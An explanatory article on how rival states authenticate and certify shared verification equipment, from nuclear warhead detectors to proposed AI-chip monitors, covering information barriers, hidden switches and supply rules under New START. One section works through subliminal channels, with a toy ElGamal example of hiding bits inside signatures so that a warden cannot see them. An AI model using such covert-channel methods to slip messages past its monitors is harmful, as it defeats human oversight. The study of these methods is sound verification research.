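# Authentication and certification of shared verification equipment, from nuclear warheads to AI chips

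## The problem of a device that two rivals must both trust

Authentication and certification are the two checks that rival states make on a measuring device before they rely on it to verify an agreement. Both terms come from nuclear arms control, where the object being measured is often secret. A state that has agreed to dismantle warheads, or to store the plutonium from them, can let foreign inspectors confirm this with radiation detectors, but a full reading would also give them information about the weapon's design. *Information barriers* (2001) traces American work on instruments that measure such an object but display only a harmless result back to at least 1990. More recent proposals for verifying treaties on artificial intelligence raise the same difficulty. There the secrets are AI models, and the device is inside or beside the chips that run them.

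The simplest arrangement is a sealed container, a detector next to it, and a closed box with a green lamp and a red one. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, describe this kind of equipment in connection with a storage site that the United States was helping to build at Mayak, Russia, for up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled weapons. Russia is the host, the party whose weapons or site the other side inspects. The United States is the inspector, the party that checks the host's declaration (many arms-control papers call it the monitoring party). The inspectors may not touch the equipment or look at the detector's data. Green means that the contents meet criteria the two governments agreed on beforehand, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and red means that they do not. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*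 (2025) calls the host the Prover and the inspector the Verifier.

### The two checks

Authentication is the inspector's check of the equipment. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001) gives a US government task force's definition of it as the process by which the monitoring party gains "appropriate confidence" that the information from a monitoring system "accurately reflects the true state of the monitored item". For the lamp box, the inspector has to establish that the builders followed the design, that the box works as designed, and that it contains no hidden feature that would turn the lamp green for the wrong item.

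Kouzes and colleagues define certification as the process by which the host assures itself that the inspection system will not divulge classified information. They also include whatever else the host requires before it lets the equipment run in its facility. One such requirement is safety, since the equipment will stand next to nuclear weapons or their components. In Brotz's account, *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, the host confirms that the equipment is safe to use and that it reveals nothing sensitive beyond what the agreement covers. The process can be very bureaucratic. For the Mayak equipment, Kouzes (2001), in *A Dictionary for Transparency*, expected Russian certification to cover both functional performance and information security, under separate laws and authorities.

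Authentication and certification both have other meanings in neighbouring fields. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* that authentication in computer security usually means validating a user's identity. The word can also apply to data, where a digital signature helps to show that a reading came from a particular sensor at a particular time and that nobody altered it afterwards. Tolk (2015), in *Authentication in Arms Control*, treats this as a related task, but it cannot replace the check on the equipment, because a device can put a valid signature on a false reading. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) traditionally used "authentication" in the data sense and called the check on equipment "vulnerability assessment". Göttsche and Kirchner (2017) use "warhead authentication" to mean the measurement that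 decides whether an item is a warhead.

A host certifies a lamp box to satisfy itself, using its own methods, and its verdict gives the inspector no assurance that the lamps are accurate. Commercial products are certified for the benefit of others. Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology, an accredited laboratory evaluates a product and a public body then issues a certificate that customers can rely on. The National Information Assurance Partnership's *Common Criteria Certificate* for one maker's keyboard-and-screen switches, for example, applies only to a specific version in the configuration that the laboratory evaluated.

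### Whom a faulty device harms

A verification device may be accurate or inaccurate, and it may or may not leak the host's secrets. An accurate device that doesn't leak harms only a host that meant to cheat. An accurate device that leaks first harms the host, whose design information reaches a rival. The leak may also harm others, since a leak to a state without nuclear weapons would contribute to the spread of those weapons.

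If the box keeps the secret but gives wrong results, the direction of the error determines who is harmed. A false green harms the inspector, who credits the host with giving up a weapon when the host has kept the material. A false red makes an honest host look like a cheat, and both sides may lose a sound agreement. Hauck, MacArthur and colleagues (2010), in *Defining the Questions*, argue that authentication has to guard against both missing a weapon and detecting one where there is none. A box that is both inaccurate and leaky can harm both parties at once. A cheating host benefits from a false green and a spying inspector benefits from a leak, so each has a motive to introduce the fault that harms the other.

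In this literature, the host usually cheats with a hidden switch, a concealed feature that makes a device work correctly in tests and give false results in use. Kouzes lists possible triggers, including an action by the operator, radiation or sound from outside, and some characteristic of the item being measured. Vavrek and colleagues worked out an example on a laboratory gamma-ray detector. Their malicious code replaced two routines in a widely used software library. Only during inspection hours, it would duplicate a random tenth of the recorded gamma rays, so that a host could remove a tenth of the gamma-emitting material from a warhead and still present it as complete. Because the attack left the analysis program itself unchanged, an inspector who compared a hash of that program (a short fingerprint of its code) with that of the agreed version would have found nothing wrong.

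### What the barrier hides

Secrecy makes such a switch hard to catch. Inspectors routinely use radiation instruments to measure nuclear waste and spent reactor fuel. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) observe in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that both parties can see all the relevant data in these measurements. An inspector who can see the whole spectrum can judge the instrument by its output.

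A classified item rules this out, so the parties use an information barrier, a set of hardware, software and procedures that lets a device measure something secret but show only an agreed, non-secret result. The box with two lamps is such a barrier. Its shielding should stop signals from escaping and prevent anyone outside from sending in a command. In the design that Kouzes and Fuller describe, a "security watchdog" shuts the system down and erases all data if somebody opens it while a classified item is present. The standard American definition adds a second function, promoting confidence that the host's declaration has been assessed accurately.

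The two functions conflict because the spectrum that the barrier withholds to protect the design is also the best evidence that the detector and the software are working. MacArthur and colleagues remark that a barrier that is very good at protecting the host's information is equally good at keeping the inspector from anything that could confirm the declaration. Nicholas, MacArthur and Budlong-Sylvester, in *Arms Control, Disarmament Verification and Authentication*, note that inspectors cannot see the object, the measurement system or the data, and ask why they should believe the lamps. Better engineering does not remove this problem. According to *Information barriers and authentication* (2001), the need for authentication follows directly from the description of a useful barrier, and *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) similarly argues that barriers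 shift the challenge of verification from the warhead to the barrier. Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues write in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems* (2001) that if the inspector cannot establish that the box is credible, it would be far cheaper to take the host's word about the container than to take the host's word about the box.

Designers have tried to recover some of the lost evidence by giving the equipment two modes. In open mode, with an unclassified radiation source in front of the detector, both parties see the full spectrum and the intermediate calculations. In closed mode they see only the lamps. Open-mode tests are good evidence that the box can measure correctly, but weaker evidence about what it does in closed mode, because changing modes could itself trip a hidden switch.

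### Who gets it last

MacArthur (2014), in *Warhead Confirmation*, begins a list of authentication options with the question "Who gets it last?" The difficulty behind it can be set out as an argument:

1. Each party wants the last private access to the device before the measurement.
2. Private access gives a party the chance to tamper.
3. Functional tests do not reveal a hidden switch.
4. Therefore whichever party checks last may trust the device, but the other has no good reason to.

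A check establishes a device's condition only up to the moment the check ends, so each side wants to be the last to have private access to the device. In warhead verification, the host normally has that last access. Kouzes and Fuller state that the inspector never has it before a classified measurement, and Brotz treats even a shop-bought instrument as host-provided if the host was the last to have sole control of it.

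Vavrek and colleagues call certification "a prime opportunity for tampering", because the host may take the equipment apart, perhaps with no inspector in the room. They assume that a state can defeat most seals, locks and passwords without detection. Kouzes and Fuller trust such measures more, at least in combination, because a host opening a sealed enclosure in view of a camera would have to defeat the seal and the camera at the same time. Inspectors might also defeat these protections, and one left alone with the equipment could install a transmitter.

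Sources disagree less than they appear to about whether testing can find a hidden switch. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, says without qualification that performance testing will not detect one. Hauck and colleagues call functional testing the strongest form of authentication, but only if it is complete and feasible, and that condition removes most of the disagreement. A complete test would have to include the switch's trigger, which only the cheat knows, and no inspector has the time or money to try every possibility. The host has a similar problem when it looks for leaks. A trial without suspicious emissions does not exclude a transmitter that stays silent until later, and some leaks need no transmitter. Tolk gives the example of a short counting time, from which an observer could infer a stronger radiation source.

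Hauck and colleagues assume that equipment that has recorded classified information may not leave the host country or go to the inspector for analysis. The inspector therefore cannot dismantle the device used for the measurement, which is the one they most want to examine. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) call the problem of building a device that both parties can trust the "certification/authentication dilemma". They concluded that in about thirty years of research no system had satisfied both parties' criteria at once.

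Several remedies address the first premise. With random selection, the host certifies several identical boxes, and the inspector picks one at random to use and another to take home and inspect privately. Other designs divide the box so that neither party has last access to all of it. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) proposes modules that one party supplies and the other can still trust. In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024), the host supplies the hardware that handles secret data, the inspector supplies the firmware that runs on it, and each has its own output unit. Dividing a device may still leave a part that all sides must share. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025)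 considers AI hardware with overlapping components from rival countries and finds that the countries would still need one secure enclosure that all of them trust. A more radical remedy is to measure without ever recording the secret, which leaves the host much less to certify.

Seals, cameras and joint custody address the second premise by making tampering harder to conceal. Rules about who supplies the equipment address none of the three premises and only determine which party has access last. Joint design and simple electronics address the third, because an inspector who understands every part of the box can look for a switch directly instead of waiting for a test to trigger one.

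Vavrek and colleagues try instead to improve the tests with a method called fuzz testing. The inspector runs the equipment through a secret, random sequence of normal and abnormal settings, hands the equipment to the host, and later repeats the sequence. Because radioactive decay is random, the two sets of spectra need to agree only within statistical error. The method detected two kinds of tampering in the laboratory, but it is hard to reconcile with the rules on custody. If the inspector repeats the sequence after the warhead measurement, the host may have to give back equipment that has handled secret data. Repeating it before the measurement lets the inspector operate the equipment, with inputs unknown to the host, after the host has certified it.

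### Unequal confidence and shared design

The definitions of the two checks seem to favour the host. MacArthur and colleagues observe that the host requires total confidence in certification, while the inspector is expected to accept "appropriate" confidence in authentication. They argue that two things work against this asymmetry. Most arms agreements are reciprocal, so the host of one visit will be the inspector on another and has reason not to take unfair advantage of its role. Either party can also veto the design, so a device that fails to convince the inspector will never be used.

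The veto is the better of the two replies. Reciprocity restrains only a state that expects to inspect in turn, and Brotz notes that a multilateral treaty may include inspectors that never act as hosts. MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both parties are committed to the agreement, although inspectors fear a hidden switch mostly because the host may not be. The veto works even against an uncommitted host, but it only lets the inspector refuse a doubtful device and go without the measurement. It does not raise the inspector's confidence. Kouzes and colleagues expect confidence in authentication to approach 100 per cent but never reach it, even at very great expense. The host may not reach total confidence either, because searching for an unknown leak is the same kind of task as searching for an unknown switch.

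The host and the inspector disagree much more about who holds the equipment than about how to build it. Of the 14 general design principles that MacArthur and colleagues list for such systems, ten concern both sides, including modularity, simplicity, minimal functionality, fully inspectable components, complete documentation and the suppression of stray radio, light or sound signals. Judging by their discussion, the two that concern only the host are that the equipment releases nothing sensitive when it fails and stores no secrets once the power is off. The inspector's two are protection from unauthorised access and tamper-indicating features, which matter less to a host whose own guards surround the building. Neither side opposes the other's additions, and each forbids the other to install "black boxes", meaning any element that it does not fully understand. Brotz in effect explains the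 overlap by noting that both sides check whether the equipment has the agreed functions and no others. An undeclared circuit worries them both, because the host fears a transmitter and the inspector fears a switch.

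## Authenticating sensor data without hiding messages in them

A signature on a reading can show whether anybody altered the data afterwards, but not whether the sensor is sound. Arms controllers first treated mutual trust as a cryptographic problem when they considered how to monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Each side would leave seismometers on the other's territory to detect underground explosions. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* records that the laboratory, which works on American nuclear weapons, fielded an unattended seismic observatory in less than 18 months during the test-ban negotiations of the late 1970s.

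The seismometers were fairly easy to protect. Engineers would put them in a steel tube, lower the tube into a drill hole and fill the hole with concrete. Anyone who tried to dig them out would shake the ground, and the seismometers would record it. The line that carried the data home was more exposed, because it started on the host's territory. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, spent years working out how to protect that data in a way the host could also accept.

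### From encryption to signatures

The inspector needs proof that the data came from the station, because the host could otherwise explode a bomb and send a made-up record of a quiet day. Encryption supplies this proof if the station and the inspector share a secret key and each message contains something the inspector expects to find. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives the example of 48 bits of data followed by 16 zeros. The station encrypts all 64 bits together, so nobody can cut off the part that represents the zeros and attach it to other data. The inspector decrypts the message and looks for the zeros. A host that invents an encrypted message without knowing the key has one chance in 65,536 (2^16) of producing them. The station can also include the time in each message to stop the host from replaying a genuine record of an earlier day.

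The host has good reason to refuse this arrangement, because it could not read the messages that a device on its soil was sending to a rival. Omura (1990) writes in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* that the host might suspect the seismometers of sending spying data as well as seismic data. The station can instead send the data in readable form and attach an authenticator, a short string that it calculates from the data and a secret key. The host can then read the data but cannot calculate a matching authenticator for data it has altered. Simmons called this approach message authentication without secrecy.

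The authenticator is still a string of bits that the host can't interpret, so the host will want to confirm that it contains nothing extra. If the same key both makes and checks authenticators, a host that can check them can also forge them. To prevent this, the inspector can hand over each key after the message has been sent. The host can then examine the message and its authenticator, but only after they have left its territory, and Simmons thought this might be an unacceptable risk with a very long message.

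Public-key cryptography, which Diffie and Hellman introduced in 1976, removes the delay. It uses two related keys, and knowing one does not in practice reveal the other. The station signs with one, which it keeps secret, and anybody may have the other to check the signatures. In Omura's account of Simmons's scheme, a tamper-proof module in the seismometer signs each block of data, and the signed block goes to both capitals and perhaps to a United Nations site. The host can check each block before forwarding it but cannot forge one. Separating signing from checking matters even more in a treaty with many members, because with a single shared key every state able to check the data could also counterfeit them. Sandia built hardware for this, and *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* (1992) describes a signing module for both bilateral and multilateral treaties.

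A signature will persuade a third party only if nobody has a copy of the signing key outside the module. An inspector that built the module might have kept a copy and could use it to sign a record of an explosion that never happened. A host caught testing could claim that the inspector had done this. Either government might also disown an embarrassing record by saying that an official had defected with the key. One precaution is to have the module generate its own key after both sides have sealed it. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) goes further by linking two or more private authentication channels, so that each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. All the parties would then have to collude to forge a record undetected, and a state outside the dispute could judge the record.

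### A message inside the signature

In many signature schemes, a single message has a large number of valid signatures, and a sender can leak information by choosing among them. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

The discovery came from a plan to count missiles. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, recalls that in 1978 the United States was considering a way for the Soviet Union to verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. According to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), trucks would have moved 100 missiles around the field along with dummy loads. A sealed unit in each silo would have reported "missile" or "no missile" through a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. As the host, the United States could safely let each report carry only that one bit.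 Ten more bits could identify any silo, since 2^10 is 1,024, and a Soviet first strike could then have aimed at 100 silos instead of 1,000.

The simplest channel that Simmons describes carries one hidden bit. The sender has two secret keys, but the host believes there is only one. A message encrypted with either key decrypts to the same text under the key that the host holds. The sender uses one key to signal 0 and the other to signal 1. The host decrypts the message, finds the text it expected and lets the message through. The hidden bit makes forgery easier because the inspector would accept twice as many encrypted messages. In the 64-bit example, a forger's chance of success rises from one in 65,536 to one in 32,768.

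Digital signatures with a random ingredient avoid even this cost. In a scheme that Taher ElGamal published in 1985, the signer draws a new random number r for every signature. The scheme uses numbers hundreds of digits long, but a toy version works with the prime 23 and the base 5, both public. Let the secret key be 3. The public key is then 5^3 mod 23 = 10, where "mod 23" means the remainder after division by 23. To sign a reading m, the station:

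1. draws an r that has no factor in common with 22;
2. calculates x = 5^r mod 23;
3. finds the y for which 3x + ry has the same remainder as m after division by 22.

The signature is the pair (x, y). Anyone can check it by confirming that 10^x · x^y and 5^m leave the same remainder when divided by 23.

Suppose the reading is 15 and whoever programmed the station wants to smuggle out the bits 11. The station keeps drawing new values of r until x, written in binary, ends in 11.

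| r | Signature (x, y) | x in binary | Last two bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | (17, 20) | 10001 | 01 | discard |
| 3 | (10, 17) | 01010 | 10 | discard |
| 9 | (11, 20) | 01011 | 11 | send |

All three pairs are valid signatures on 15. The host sees only the last one, and it passes the check. The inspector can read the two hidden bits directly from x without a secret key, given a prior agreement on where to look. With numbers of realistic size, about one draw in four ends in the right two bits, and hiding k bits takes about 2^k draws. Hiding the ten bits that identify a silo would take about a thousand draws, which is trivial for a modern computer. Forty bits would take about a trillion, so this method suits only short messages.

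Simmons found a much larger channel in the same scheme, in which the sender uses the hidden message as r. A recipient who knows the secret signing key can usually solve the signing equation for r and so recover the message. In the toy version, the signature (10, 17) on the reading 15 gives r = 3. The hidden message can be about as long as the open one. The signature is as hard as before for anyone else to forge, but the recipient must have the signing key and could therefore forge signatures too. That would be a serious drawback between strangers, but an inspector that supplied the sensor may already have the key.

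ScienceBlogs reports that the US National Security Agency accepted Simmons's attack in theory but thought it easy to prevent in practice. The agency had a point, because some schemes, such as basic RSA, another public-key method, allow only one valid signature for each message if the signer has constructed the key properly. But the host must be able to require such a scheme and check the key, and in the silo plan the other side built the module. The United States never used the plan, which Simmons said was too expensive. One reader of ScienceBlogs doubts that the treaty of the time limited Minuteman missiles at all and suspects that Simmons was thinking of a later missile, the MX, but the leak works the same way for either.

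The network that monitors for nuclear tests uses digital signatures that depend on a random number. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing to implement the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted the US Digital Signature Algorithm for its monitoring stations in 1999 and has since added an elliptic-curve version. *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (Simmons, 1993) had already shown that the algorithm derives from ElGamal's and can carry hidden messages in the same way. The risk is probably smaller than in the silo plan, because a foreign government would not automatically have the secret key that the larger channel requires. In April 2026, the CTBTO course *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations* taught operators to generate the stations' keys.

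### The prisoners and the warden

Simmons (1984), in *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*, presented the difficulty as a story that cryptographers still use. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but all their letters pass through the warden, who forbids anything he cannot read. Seberry notes in *A Subliminal Channel in Codes for Authentication Without Secrecy* that the warden allows letters because he hopes to deceive at least one of the prisoners. The prisoners therefore insist on authenticating their letters, and they hide the escape plan in the authenticators. In a test ban, the sensor and the inspector's laboratory are the prisoners, and the host is the warden.

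A warden who only reads the messages is unlikely to find a hidden one. Simmons showed that, under reasonable conditions, detecting that a hidden channel exists can be as hard as breaking the cipher. *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) therefore proposed an active warden who rewrites the messages as they pass, and suggested that the host country could play this role in treaty verification.

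In Desmedt's scheme, the sensor sends its data openly and then proves they are genuine by answering random questions from the inspector. Before each round of questions, the sensor sends a number, which the host multiplies by a random factor of its own and passes on. When the sensor answers, the host checks the answer, multiplies it by a matching factor so that the inspector's check still works, and passes that on too. Multiplying by a truly random factor makes the result random, which destroys any pattern the sensor put into its numbers. The host cannot impersonate the sensor because it lacks the secret needed to answer. The host also scrambles the inspector's questions, which could otherwise carry hidden commands to the sensor.

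The inspector has to trust the host very little here, because a host that failed to randomise the numbers would only expose itself to spying. However, the proof works only once, for the inspector who asked the questions, and leaves no signature to show to a third party later. Desmedt also designed a version that produces lasting signatures, but described it as less practical. Rewriting the numbers also doesn't stop a sensor from signalling through the timing of its transmissions or small variations in the electrical signal. Desmedt relied on separate work by Simmons to deal with those channels. Researchers have since proposed a similar rewriting device for the traffic leaving AI data centres.

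### The assumption of a sound sensor

This mathematics protects data that a sensor has already recorded. At the start of the 1988 paper, Simmons assumes that a data acquisition system exists and that the parties can cheat only by forging, modifying or retransmitting its data. On that basis, after nearly two decades of work, Simmons announced that "a complete technical solution is in hand".

The host depends on the assumption as much as the inspector does. In Simmons's scheme, the host checks for hidden content by comparing the message with what it expects. This is easy when the message is "missile" or "no missile", because the host knows where its missiles are. But a seismic station produces roughly 100 million bits a day, and the last digits of its readings are unpredictable noise. A dishonest sensor could replace some of that noise with a hidden message before signing the data. The hidden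 message would survive both a signature scheme without random choices and a warden who rewrites only the authenticator.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) treats digital protection as half of the method for authenticating test-ban monitoring data. In the other half, analysts watch each station's background for sudden changes and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network, and the equipment sits in locked vaults with intrusion switches. Analysts can make these comparisons because a large explosion shakes many seismometers and every party may study all the records. A detector beside a warhead container, however, has no distant stations to confirm its reading, and an information barrier hides its raw data.

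## Equipment supplied by the host, the inspector or both

Nothing outside the room can confirm a warhead detector's readings, so negotiators care a good deal about who supplies the detector. Under host supply, the host provides the equipment, as the United States did for a demonstration to Russian officials in 2000, and the inspector has to authenticate it. Under inspector supply, the inspector provides the equipment and the host has to certify it. Under split supply, each side provides some of the parts and checks the other's parts.

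| Supply rule | Who starts with confidence | Who must check | Attack that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The host | The inspector, for accuracy | The host builds in a hidden switch |
| Inspector | The inspector | The host, for leaks and safety | The inspector hides a recorder or transmitter, or the host tampers during its check |
| Split | Each side, in its own parts | Each side, for the other's parts | Either side hides a feature in its own parts |

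New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, applied different rules to different instruments. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, inspectors brought their own tape measures, compasses, torches and seals. The host provided the cameras, the printers and the satellite receivers used to confirm the position of a missile silo. Inspectors also brought the neutron detectors, unless a joint commission of the two countries agreed to use the host's.

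### Neutron detectors under New START

New START inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, but the front of a missile can also carry other objects. If the host said an object was not nuclear, the host had the right to demonstrate this with a neutron detector. Plutonium gives off neutrons, while ordinary materials give off hardly any.

Before the first such inspection, the inspecting country sent the host one example of each model of detector to buy or examine. The treaty gave the host 30 days to say whether it would accept the model, although Vavrek and colleagues describe the equipment as going to the host 30 days before an inspection. Once the host agreed, the inspecting country delivered one to three sets to each point of entry. There the host's experts had eight hours to partly disassemble the sets, without damaging anything and with the inspecting country's representatives present.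 The sets then stayed in a secure room at the point of entry, in the inspector's tamper-proof containers, and nobody could access them unless both sides were present.

The host could therefore study a detector in private, but not one that the inspectors were going to use. Storage was the weak point because the room was on the host's territory. On each visit the inspectors looked for signs that somebody had opened the containers. If they found signs on all of them, they could use an extra set they had brought. This precaution works only if a break-in leaves signs, which Vavrek and colleagues doubt.

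Even when the inspectors supplied the detector, the host's escort operated it. The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which the two countries had set up under the earlier START treaty, had already given escorts this task. The escort took two background counts at least 50 metres from the front of the missile and averaged them. The threshold was that average plus four times its square root, so a background of 100 counts gave a threshold of 140. The escort then took two counts at a spot the inspectors had chosen on the object. If the average of these counts was at or below the threshold, the object passed as non-nuclear. A higher average went into the inspection report. If the background exceeded 450 counts, the escort normally had to find another place to measure it, since a high background raises the threshold and could hide a weak source.

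The host could accept a rival's detector because this one could reveal so little. It counted neutrons without recording a spectrum, and an object that was truly non-nuclear contained no warhead design to reveal. The rules also let the host keep real warheads out of the measurement, either by moving the object at least 50 metres from the missile or by putting up shields to block neutrons from the warheads beside it.

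Authentication was correspondingly light. The inspectors held a small neutron source against the detector and compared its sensitivity with the laboratory value marked on it, allowing a difference of up to 15 per cent. Vavrek and colleagues class this as functional testing, with little or no search for tampering in the counter's software. The test would expose a detector that had lost sensitivity, but not a hidden switch that dropped counts when triggered. The escort holding the detector would have been well placed to trigger such a switch.

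If the commission accepted the host's own detectors, the inspectors gained most of the rights that the host had when the inspectors supplied the detectors, including a sample to study and partial disassembly. They also received documents explaining the detector's physical principles and design. But their routine test was weaker. After the first check, they could normally use a neutron source only once every two years. At other times the detector passed if two background counts differed by no more than 30 per cent of their average, so a counter that always showed a plausible background, regardless of what was in front of it, would also have passed.

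Inspectors routinely supply the equipment for IAEA safeguards at civil nuclear plants in states without nuclear weapons. These hosts have no warhead designs to protect, and both sides can see the data. However, the hosts have access to the equipment for much longer than eight hours. Vavrek and colleagues note that inspectors often leave it in locked cabinets at a power station or fuel plant and rely on tags, seals and cameras to show that nobody has altered it.

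### The end of New START inspections

The New START procedures fell out of use before the treaty ended. According to NTI, a nuclear-security organisation, the United States and Russia agreed to halt inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. The United States tried to restart them in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty and stopped carrying out its verification provisions, while promising to keep to its main limits. In September 2025 it offered to observe those limits for a year after the treaty's expiry, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, apparently did not respond before the treaty expired.

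New START expired on 5 February 2026. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported that this left the United States and Russia without binding limits, inspections or a verification regime. Nothing has replaced the inspections. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a new treaty should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

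### Split supply for measuring nuclear tests

Measuring a nuclear explosion without learning secrets is much harder than measuring an object that contains no nuclear material. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually known as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, prohibited American and Soviet underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons. It came into force only in December 1990, with a new protocol that let each country measure the other's larger tests at the test site.

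In the protocol's main on-site method, inspectors from the rival state put measuring cables into a hole near the one that holds the bomb. When the bomb explodes, a shock wave spreads through the rock, and the cables record how far it has travelled at each moment. The inspectors use the speed of the shock to calculate the explosion's size, or yield. But the cables, which run to the inspectors' recording station, also pick up the electromagnetic pulse from the explosion. The host has to let the shock data through while preventing the inspectors from recording other signals that might reveal how the weapon works.

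The inspectors brought the cables, recorders and computers, but the host had the right to examine a sample set in detail first. The inspecting country gave at least 30 days' notice before delivering the set, and sent a full inventory and electrical diagrams at least a week before delivery. The host then had up to 45 days to approve the equipment or object in writing, and had to return it within 50 days of delivery. An objection had to identify the unacceptable feature and be based on the host's requirements for safety, security, non-intrusiveness or containment (keeping radioactive gas underground). The inspecting country could modify the equipment and submit it again. The long examination protected the host's secrets, while the deadline and the duty to give reasons made it harder for the host to block verification by stalling.

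Equipment for an actual test had to match the approved sample. Unless the inspecting country sent two identical sets, the host could examine the equipment alone for up to 30 days before taking it to the test site. During that time, the host could tamper with it unobserved. The inspectors then had five days to certify that the equipment worked, but this check might well have missed a hidden switch.

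The host supplied one component of the recording system, an "anti-intrusiveness device" that went into every cable between the measuring hole and the recording station. It interrupted the line to stop signals that had nothing to do with measuring the shock. The protocol divided control over it as follows:

- The host provided the device, so it did not have to trust a rival's equipment to protect its secrets.
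- The host had to choose from types that both countries had approved, and the device was not allowed to block the data needed for the yield. This protected the inspector's measurement.
- The inspectors installed it while the host watched, so both sides knew how it fitted into the line.
- Until the final rehearsal, both sides could test and monitor it, but neither could touch it unless the other was watching. This prevented either from having the last private access before the rehearsal.
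- When everybody left the area before the explosion, the host alone gained control of the trigger. The inspectors could not prevent the interruption or delay it until they had recorded something secret.

That last clause favours the host, which could cut the line for too long and destroy the measurement. But the protocol provided for instruments in the inspector's recording station to monitor the length of the interruption, and a gap in the record would raise suspicion. The inspectors could also measure a test of more than 50 kilotons with their own seismometers at three stations in the host country. A device that distorted the shock signal without cutting it would be harder to notice. The inspectors would have to find that feature when they approved or tested the device, or notice that the yield did not match the seismic record.

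The protocol reversed the roles for timing. The inspectors supplied a device that used the electromagnetic pulse in their cables to mark the moment of the explosion, and the host could monitor the device and record its signal. On request, the host also had to send its own timing pulse, accurate to one microsecond. This meant the inspectors did not have to rely on the host's clock, and the host could see what information they were getting from the electromagnetic pulse.

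After the explosion, both sides entered the recording station together. The inspectors made two identical copies of the data, the host chose one, and the inspectors kept only the other. If the inspectors had tried to keep extra data on one copy, the host might have picked that copy. The host could then examine the used equipment alone for 30 days, and the protocol did not count erasing its memory as damage. These rules protected the host against a recorder that had secretly stored more data than the inspectors declared.

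American inspectors never had the chance to use these procedures at a Soviet test. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) dates the last Soviet test to 24 October 1990, about seven weeks before the treaty came into force. The United States conducted more than a dozen further tests in Nevada, so only Soviet and later Russian inspectors could have used the rules in that period. The protocol is good evidence of what two rivals were willing to sign, but weaker evidence that the arrangement would survive an attempt to cheat.

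Van der Vink and Paine also doubt that the two countries needed such elaborate arrangements. They argue that American opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty of seismic measurements. A few Soviet tests appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but all fell within the scatter expected, at 90 per cent confidence, if the Soviet Union was obeying the limit. If van der Vink and Paine are right, seismometers outside the host's territory could have done most of the monitoring, with no equipment for the host to certify.

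### How far the supplier's advantage goes

At first, equipment supplied by the host generally protects the host's secrets better, while equipment supplied by the inspector gives the inspector more reason to trust the results. These advantages do not always last until the measurement.

Under the 1990 protocol, equipment supplied by the inspecting country was less certain to give true readings when that country sent only one set, because the host could spend 30 days alone with it. The inspectors regained exclusive control of the equipment at the test site and, knowing its original design, could check it for changes. But if the host hid its changes well, the inspectors might trust their own equipment more than they should.

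Host-supplied equipment can also be fairly convincing when the inspector already knows the correct reading. New START inspectors tested the host's satellite receivers at two places with agreed coordinates, one chosen by the escort and the other by an inspector. A receiver passed if its latitude and longitude were each within 12 seconds of arc of the agreed values, which for latitude is about 370 metres. The inspectors then sealed the receivers in a container, which the escort kept until they reached the silo. All the test places lay within 20 kilometres of where the inspectors' equipment was examined, so a determined host could still have built a receiver that was accurate near the point of entry and wrong elsewhere. The treaty also let the host choose between the American and Russian satellite systems, so a host could supply both the receiver and the signal. The two countries had to promise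 not to interfere with the satellites.

Supplying the equipment helps a host protect its secrets, but how much depends on where the parts come from. Few hosts make every component themselves. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, note that somebody could swap a component in even a very simple circuit at the factory or during shipping. They leave the origin of parts to treaty negotiations. A host that buys parts abroad may unknowingly build a device that leaks its secrets. Supplying the equipment can also reveal the host's technology, since the inspector will want samples, diagrams and permission to take the equipment apart. That disclosure does little harm with a neutron counter but could do more with an advanced detector.

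Who supplies the equipment matters less when the inspector can check its output against a known answer and the raw reading contains no secrets. New START's neutron counter largely met both conditions because it measured objects that were supposed to be non-nuclear. A detector that examines a real warhead meets neither condition, and Vavrek and colleagues expect a treaty that includes such measurements to need much stricter authentication than New START did.

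## Disputes over imaging and radiation equipment under INF and START

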